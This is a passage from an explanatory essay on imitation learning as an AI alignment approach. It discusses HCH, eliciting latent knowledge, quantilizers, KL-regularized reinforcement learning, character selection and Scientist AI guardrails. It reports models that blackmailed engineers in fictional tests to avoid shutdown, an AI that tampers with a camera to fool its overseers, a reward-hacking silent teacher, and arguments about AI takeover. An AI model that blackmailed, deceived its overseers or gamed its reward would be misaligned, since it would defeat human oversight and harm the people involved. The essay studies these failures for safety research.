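| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 47.6% | 54.8% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 4.6% | 31.1% |

Qu checked Gemma's training records and found that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before reinforcement learning began. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start from, which would explain why Gemma looked like an exception. The other two models had learned the parts but never combined them correctly, so they never received a reward.

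On this account, reinforcement learning can turn a very rare success into a dependable skill and then build on it, but it needs a first success to start from, which usually comes from pretraining. The disagreement over whether reinforcement learning "creates" abilities is then partly about whether a model already has a solution that it would find once in a million tries. These experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so they give little idea of how far the process could go with the computing power available to OpenAI or Anthropic.

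### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton doubt that imitation alone can reach superhuman intelligence, and they argue that new theorems and discoveries lie beyond what people have written down. They also argue that a model can't learn a strategy that its human raters fail to appreciate if those raters score its answers by how good they look, rather than by what happens when someone acts on them. They want AI systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions.

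The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the training text can contain all the parts of a discovery without the discovery itself, and models can sometimes combine parts that no single writer had all of.

Reinforcement learning can add information that most of the writers a model learned from didn't have. Suppose most of them say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Sampling at a low temperature, taking a majority vote, and sampling whole answers in proportion to a power of their probability will all settle on Sydney, because these methods use only the model's own probabilities. Reinforcement learning will settle on Canberra if the reward comes from someone who has checked the answer. No reweighting of the writers' answers can replace that check. For the same reason, a proof checker or a program's output can correct a mistake that most mathematicians would make.

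But the reward works only because some of the writers got it right. If the model never said "Canberra", there would be no correct answer to reinforce. Yue and colleagues make a similar point by comparing language models with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. A Go player chooses among a few hundred moves at most, whereas a language model that hadn't learned from human text would write gibberish and almost never earn a reward. Human text gives the model a place to start, although it may also keep the model from exploring approaches that people never tried.

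Their results don't refute Silver and Sutton, because the models did little of what Silver and Sutton propose. Each model answered a question once, received feedback on whether the answer was right, and moved on. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer interaction with an environment might produce the new abilities they didn't find.

The 2026 results fit both sides of this argument. According to Scientific American, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture used known tools, which suggests that human writing contained much of what the model needed. But a model that has only had pretraining might never have combined those tools, or might have done so once in a billion attempts. We could test this by giving such a model the same problem, an enormous number of tries and a program to check the proofs. If it succeeded, imitation and search would have been enough, although the checker would still have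 had to pick out the proof.

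## Human imitation as an alignment target

Reinforcement learning can correct mistakes that most writers make, but only if the reward is right. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of rewards that went wrong. Researchers rewarded a simulated humanoid for walking, and it learned to move in a bizarre way. Agents also earned high scores by exploiting errors in their simulators. An AI that imitates a trusted person has no score to exploit, and nobody has to write down everything the person cares about.

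Paul Christiano's Arbital post *Against mimicry* describes a copycat, a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. If the prediction is good, the copycat won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. *Foom & Doom 2* says imitation makes it easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from today's language models. It predicts that future systems will get their competence from reinforcement learning instead and will be much harder to align.

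### Which person, and in what state

Suppose Rosa handles refund requests for a shop. The rules allow refunds for 30 days after a purchase, but she has always believed the limit is 14 days. Late in the afternoon, she sometimes misreads a date and refuses a valid request. The table shows how a system would handle three requests, depending on what it imitates.

| Target | Day 10, late afternoon | Day 20 | Day 40, customer was in hospital |
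|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa as she is | Usually refunds | Refuses | Refuses |
| Rosa, sampled at a temperature near 0 | Refunds | Refuses | Refuses |
| A character who knows the rules and follows them | Refunds | Refunds | Refuses |
| Rosa with all the facts and time to think | Refunds | Refunds | Whatever she would decide |

The targets differ in which of Rosa's habits count as mistakes, much as the linguists' actual and ideal speakers differ in which utterances count as errors. A low temperature removes the misread dates because they are occasional, but keeps the 14-day limit because Rosa applies it consistently. Her decisions alone don't show that the limit is a mistake rather than the shop's policy. Pooling them with other clerks' decisions would help if most of those clerks knew the shop's actual rule, but not if Rosa had trained them all.

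The same thing can happen with moral views. If most writers in some century defend slavery, a model trained on their writing and sampled at a temperature near 0 will leave out their scattered spelling mistakes but defend slavery every time. A better-informed writer with longer to think might have sided with the minority who opposed it.

Text contains some evidence about which habits people would give up. People apologize, publish corrections and campaign against things they used to do, and a model has to predict that text too. But somebody still has to decide which changes of mind were improvements, since people also abandon good principles under pressure.

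A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* shares the worry that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Rosa may be a conscientious clerk, for example, but nobody has seen how she would behave if she commanded an army.

### A person who can consult copies

Nobody can record the decisions of a Rosa with unlimited time, but Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, proposes a way to define such a person. Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He considered it the best precise definition he had of a person's "enlightened judgment".

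Suppose Hugh has time to add only two numbers, and someone asks him for the sum of eight. He asks one copy of himself for the sum of the first four and another for the sum of the last four, then adds their answers. Each of those copies asks two more copies to add a pair each, then adds their answers. Seven Hughs do one addition each, and the first gives an answer he couldn't have reached alone. This works because the questions get smaller. If Hugh passed on the original question unchanged, every copy would do the same and nobody would add anything.

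A commenter asked what ten levels of Hughs could do if each had a day to think and could ask ten questions of Hughs on the level below. That comes to 1 + 10 + … + 10⁹ days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that a somewhat stronger version of this might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. The commenter was less sure, because a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. The scheme only works on problems that can be divided into pieces one person can finish in a day, and nobody knows how many important problems can be.

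Consulting copies can also correct occasional mistakes. Suppose a question needs 111 Hughs, with one at the top, ten below him and a hundred below them. If each is right 99 per cent of the time, all of them are right only 33 per cent of the time. If three copies who make mistakes independently vote on each answer, all the answers are right 97 per cent of the time. But every copy of Rosa believes in the 14-day limit, and voting won't change that unless one of them thinks to look up the rules.

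Another objection is that the definition may not pick out a single process. Some answer might persuade any Hugh who reads it to repeat it, and a machine that always gave that answer would also satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't unique unless the questions eventually run out, and said that someone would have to rule out bad solutions.

Any real version would use a trained predictor, P, in place of the perfect copies. Christiano defined HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This can't be more capable than P, and he suspected it would be less capable. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because the more guarded the person is, the less help they accept from the machine.

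### Answers that people would believe

A predictor may have learned things that no person knows, and training it on people's answers may not get it to report them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there.

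To predict that video correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and his co-authors would like to train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to say whether the diamond is really there. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, and two quite different reporters would do well on those. A direct translator answers from the AI's representation of what happened in the vault, while a human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

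Suppose people label a thousand videos and get three wrong because of a trick they didn't notice. The direct translator disagrees with three of the labels and the human simulator with none, so the human simulator has the lower loss. If people make no mistakes, the two reporters have the same loss. The students in weak-to-strong training that began to copy their supervisors' mistakes had a similar problem, but researchers had the correct answers in that case and could see the copying.

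Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposed remedy, in which developers could reward reporters whose answers differ between two situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so it would not earn the reward. But a reporter might also pass by reacting to some other hidden difference, such as the position of a guard.

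Christiano and his co-authors don't show that training would produce the human simulator. They look for methods that work even in the worst case, so they have to consider the human simulator as long as nothing rules it out.

Another approach is to put the model's knowledge into a form that people can use themselves. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, explains this with photographs of dogs. In the labelled photographs every husky stands on snow, but in the unlabelled ones some stand on grass. A network might learn that a picture with a white lower half shows a husky. Imitative generalization instead searches for written instructions z with the highest

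ln P(z) + Σ ln P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability they would give label yᵢ to photograph xᵢ if they believed the instructions. Models trained to imitate people's judgments estimate both. People then use the winning instructions to label the new photographs.

Suppose people find "huskies are fluffy dogs that look like wolves" a thousand times as plausible as "huskies are pictures with snow at the bottom". If both predict the labels equally well, the description of the dog has a log probability higher by ln 1000, or 6.9, and people will recognize the huskies on grass. But snow may be easier to spot than a resemblance to a wolf. If the snow rule gives each husky's label a probability of 0.99 and the description of the dog gives it 0.95, each photograph shifts the difference by 0.041 in favour of the snow rule, which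 becomes the more probable of the two after 168 photographs. People's judgements of plausibility can identify some regularities as errors, which a record of behaviour can't do, but enough data can still outweigh those judgements.

The post calls the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching through long texts is hard, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may not fit into words that people can follow. One alternative is a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as dogs' ears, but someone then has to make sure the notes are true.

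### Whether imitation keeps a system within human limits

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano objects to imitation as a goal because a real imitator will be imperfect. His example is a person who stacks some blocks in about three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never stacks them that slowly, so the robot imitates the person better by knocking them over every time, which at least matches what the person does 5 per cent of the time.

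A language model is in the robot's position when it imitates someone who looked up a date before writing it down. It can copy the confident sentence, but it can't look up the date first.

A perfect imitator raises the opposite problem, because predicting people exactly may take abilities they don't have, as Yudkowsky's list of primes showed. This matters less if the system only does what a person would do, and Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that we should expect this. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did, so an AI that took control and then let humanity die out would be imitating people very poorly.

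Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. In one, from the post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger argues that people plan their decisions, so a competent imitator will probably contain a planner. As Cohen and Hutter restate the argument, "achieve this goal" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would", so the imitator may learn the simpler one, and the best way to achieve a goal may involve taking over the world. They reply that a system clever enough to take over the world would be clever enough to notice that people plan differently.

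Another argument is that a model could contain a hidden agent with its own goal, which imitates people during training and pursues the goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter note that such a model would need one part to work out what a person would do and another, the agent, to decide whether to pass on the result. During training, the agent would be useful only when it passed the result on. A constant could do the same, so training should put the agent's parameters to better use. This is a good reason to think hidden agents are unlikely in an imitator, though it assumes training is thorough enough to find and reuse idle parts of the network.

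Yudkowsky suggests that a predictor must choose what to think about, and that whatever makes those choices might try to take over more computers to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that those choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation, so whatever makes them has no reason to consider such effects. That is true of next-token training, but an agent that runs programs while it works does observe such effects.

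Their main argument is persuasive for a system that acts as one person at one person's speed. But a company could run a million copies of a good imitator at a hundred times human speed. Each copy might be faithful, yet together they could do things no person has done, which is the purpose of HCH. The argument also covers only extinction. People commit fraud and start wars, and an accurate imitator of such a person could do the same.

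### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator and proved limits on how much its behaviour can differ from the demonstrator's, even while it is still learning. The imitator assigns weights to many possible models of the demonstrator and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, θ, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action.

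Suppose only two models of Rosa are serious candidates. One predicts that she grants a certain kind of refund 70 per cent of the time, and the other predicts 50 per cent. The imitator grants the refund with probability 0.5, refuses it with probability 0.3 and asks Rosa with probability 0.2.

As long as the true model is among the serious ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than Rosa would, so it never does anything she would never do. If she makes some disastrous decision one time in a thousand, the imitator makes it on its own at most one time in a thousand. Otherwise, the decision happens only when the imitator asks Rosa and she makes it herself.

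The first theorem limits how often it asks:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where the sum runs over all time steps, |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the weight the true model had at the start. An endless sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink, so requests become rare, although they may never stop. The second theorem says that the true model stays among the serious ones for ever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. When it does, the imitator's behaviour converges to the demonstrator's, and events that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely.

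In the paper's toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to fussy clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The theorem's bound on requests for help is far looser. With 17 possible actions, about half a million models that start with equal weight, and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although an imitator that asked at every step would make only 32,768 requests.

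Unlike earlier proofs, this one doesn't assume that the world restarts after each mistake. But it does assume that the true model is on the list, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. It also requires α to be set well below w, whose value nobody knows, and the demonstrator to remain available. Even then, the imitator is only as good as the demonstrator, so it will also learn Rosa's 14-day limit.

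*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a similarly cautious agent that pursues a reward and should do at least about as well as its human mentor. The agent might do much better than some mentors, but the paper supports this only with a toy case and informal arguments.

### Choosing among the things a person might do

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a compromise between imitating people and pursuing a goal. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It then ranks these actions by how well they serve a stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction q.

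Restricting the choice to the top q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before and rules out the rest. If the danger is a harm that the stated goal overlooks, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of imitating the person.

Suppose a person's action is disastrous one time in 10,000, and q is 0.01. Out of a million actions the person might take, 100 are disasters and 10,000 are in the top group. In the worst case, all 100 disasters are in the top group, so the quantilizer picks one with probability 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. A system that always picked the top-ranked action might cause a disaster every time.

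A low temperature favours the most common action, whereas a quantilizer can choose a good action that people seldom take. Unlike plain imitation, quantilization needs someone to write down a goal, though not a perfect one. *When to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people may forget some failures when they write a reward, but are unlikely to leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. The goal can then screen out common mistakes, while staying close to human behaviour limits the rare ones.

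Repetition quickly weakens the guarantee. Over 100 actions, the person in the example has about a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while a quantilizer that met the guarantee's worst case on every action would have a 63 per cent chance. Ranking whole plans of 100 actions doesn't help, because the limit becomes 100 times 1 per cent, which is 100 per cent. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

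Chatbot developers use a related method. During reinforcement learning they penalize the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself that only predicts text. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln [π(a)/β(a)],

where π(a) is the probability that the new model gives action a and β(a) is the probability that the earlier one gave it. For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the divergence from the person it starts from is ln 100, or 4.6.

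Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show why it is risky to measure this distance from an imitator instead of from the trusted person. Suppose the person would never take a certain action, but the imitator hasn't seen enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A model that always takes the action is infinitely far from the person but only ln 1000, or about 6.9, from the imitator. They prove that however much data an ideal Bayesian imitator has, it keeps giving some probability to actions the person would never take, because new situations keep arising. In a new situation, it can't rule out behaviour that is simple to describe, such as getting as much reward as possible.

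In another experiment, the pretrained model Mixtral played a teacher and was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. When the KL divergence from the pretrained model could reach 20 over a whole conversation, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student did the same. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because after several empty messages the pretrained model is likely to produce another. GPT-3.5 judged the original teacher better than this one 89 per cent of the time.

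The silent teacher was unhelpful rather than dangerous, and the experiment doesn't test whether getting the highest reward usually requires simple behaviour. It does show that a model can stay fairly close to an imitator of people while behaving in a way that hardly any person would. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose measuring distance from the imitator that asks for help instead, because that imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

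### Selecting a character

A prompt or further training can also make a model play a particular character. Marks and colleagues describe a language model as an author or actor that can play a vast range of characters, including the assistant that people talk to. The model learns these characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them. Anthropic, where Marks and colleagues work, says in a summary of the theory that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. Marks and colleagues recommend adding more examples of admirable AIs to the training data, so that developers have better characters to select from.

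In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the character of earlier models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to the newsletter *How Anthropic aligns its models*, this behaviour came from the pretrained model and not from a faulty reward, because the later training consisted of ordinary chat and didn't cover agents that use tools.

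Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the model didn't face the dilemmas itself in those examples. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

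A possible explanation is that training examples shift a model's weights on different characters, much as context shifts its weights on different writers. Suppose a model starts with equal weight on a kind character and a calculating one who behaves well when that serves its interests. Both would refuse to blackmail an engineer in a training example, so the refusal alone barely changes the weights. But if the kind character mentions the harm to the engineer in half its refusals, and the calculating one in 5 per cent, a single refusal that mentions the harm moves the odds to ten to one in favour of the kind character. The experiments fit this account but don't test it directly.

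A constitution partly restores the written goal that imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. A constitution is easier to write than a formula because pretraining has already taught the model roughly what people mean by "honest" or "fair". But people disagree about values, as the annotators of offensive jokes did, so the company writing it has to decide whose idea of good character to use.

A model that plays a character might also play the wrong one. Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario, from Gwern Branwen, in which a model comes to treat its own actions as part of a story about a superintelligent AI and continues the story by taking over the world. They reply that the person writing such a story wouldn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of that person wouldn't either. But their reply doesn't apply to blackmail, because any competent novelist can write a threatening email,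 and an agent with access to an email account can send it.

Some researchers doubt that an AI's underlying motives are human at all. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* takes seriously the fear that training produces a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high rewards, and that these will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. It finds this fear less worrying for AIs of intermediate ability. An AI character's good behavior in today's tests is some evidence against the fear, but weak evidence about how it would behave in very different situations.

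### Predicting without acting

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no character and pursues no goals. One part would produce theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of their uncertainty. People could use the AI for research, or as a guardrail that checks other AIs' actions before they happen.

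With enough other evidence about the refund rule, such a system should conclude from Rosa's records that she refuses refunds on day 20 because she is wrong about the rule. Its target is therefore the knowledge behind the writing instead of the writer. But it has to separate what people say about refunds from what is true about refunds, and a human simulator would do that badly even though it would match people's answers perfectly.

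A predictor can be harmful even if it has no goals. The AI in the vault combines a predictor with a search for plans that look good, and someone could attach a similar search to a Scientist AI.

Keeping track of uncertainty should help the guardrail. It could block an action if any plausible theory predicts serious harm, much as the imitator that asks for help uses the lowest probability from any plausible model. Like the imitator, it would be too cautious in situations that nobody has seen before, because plausible theories disagree most there. It would therefore stop many harmless actions in the kind of new research it was meant to protect.
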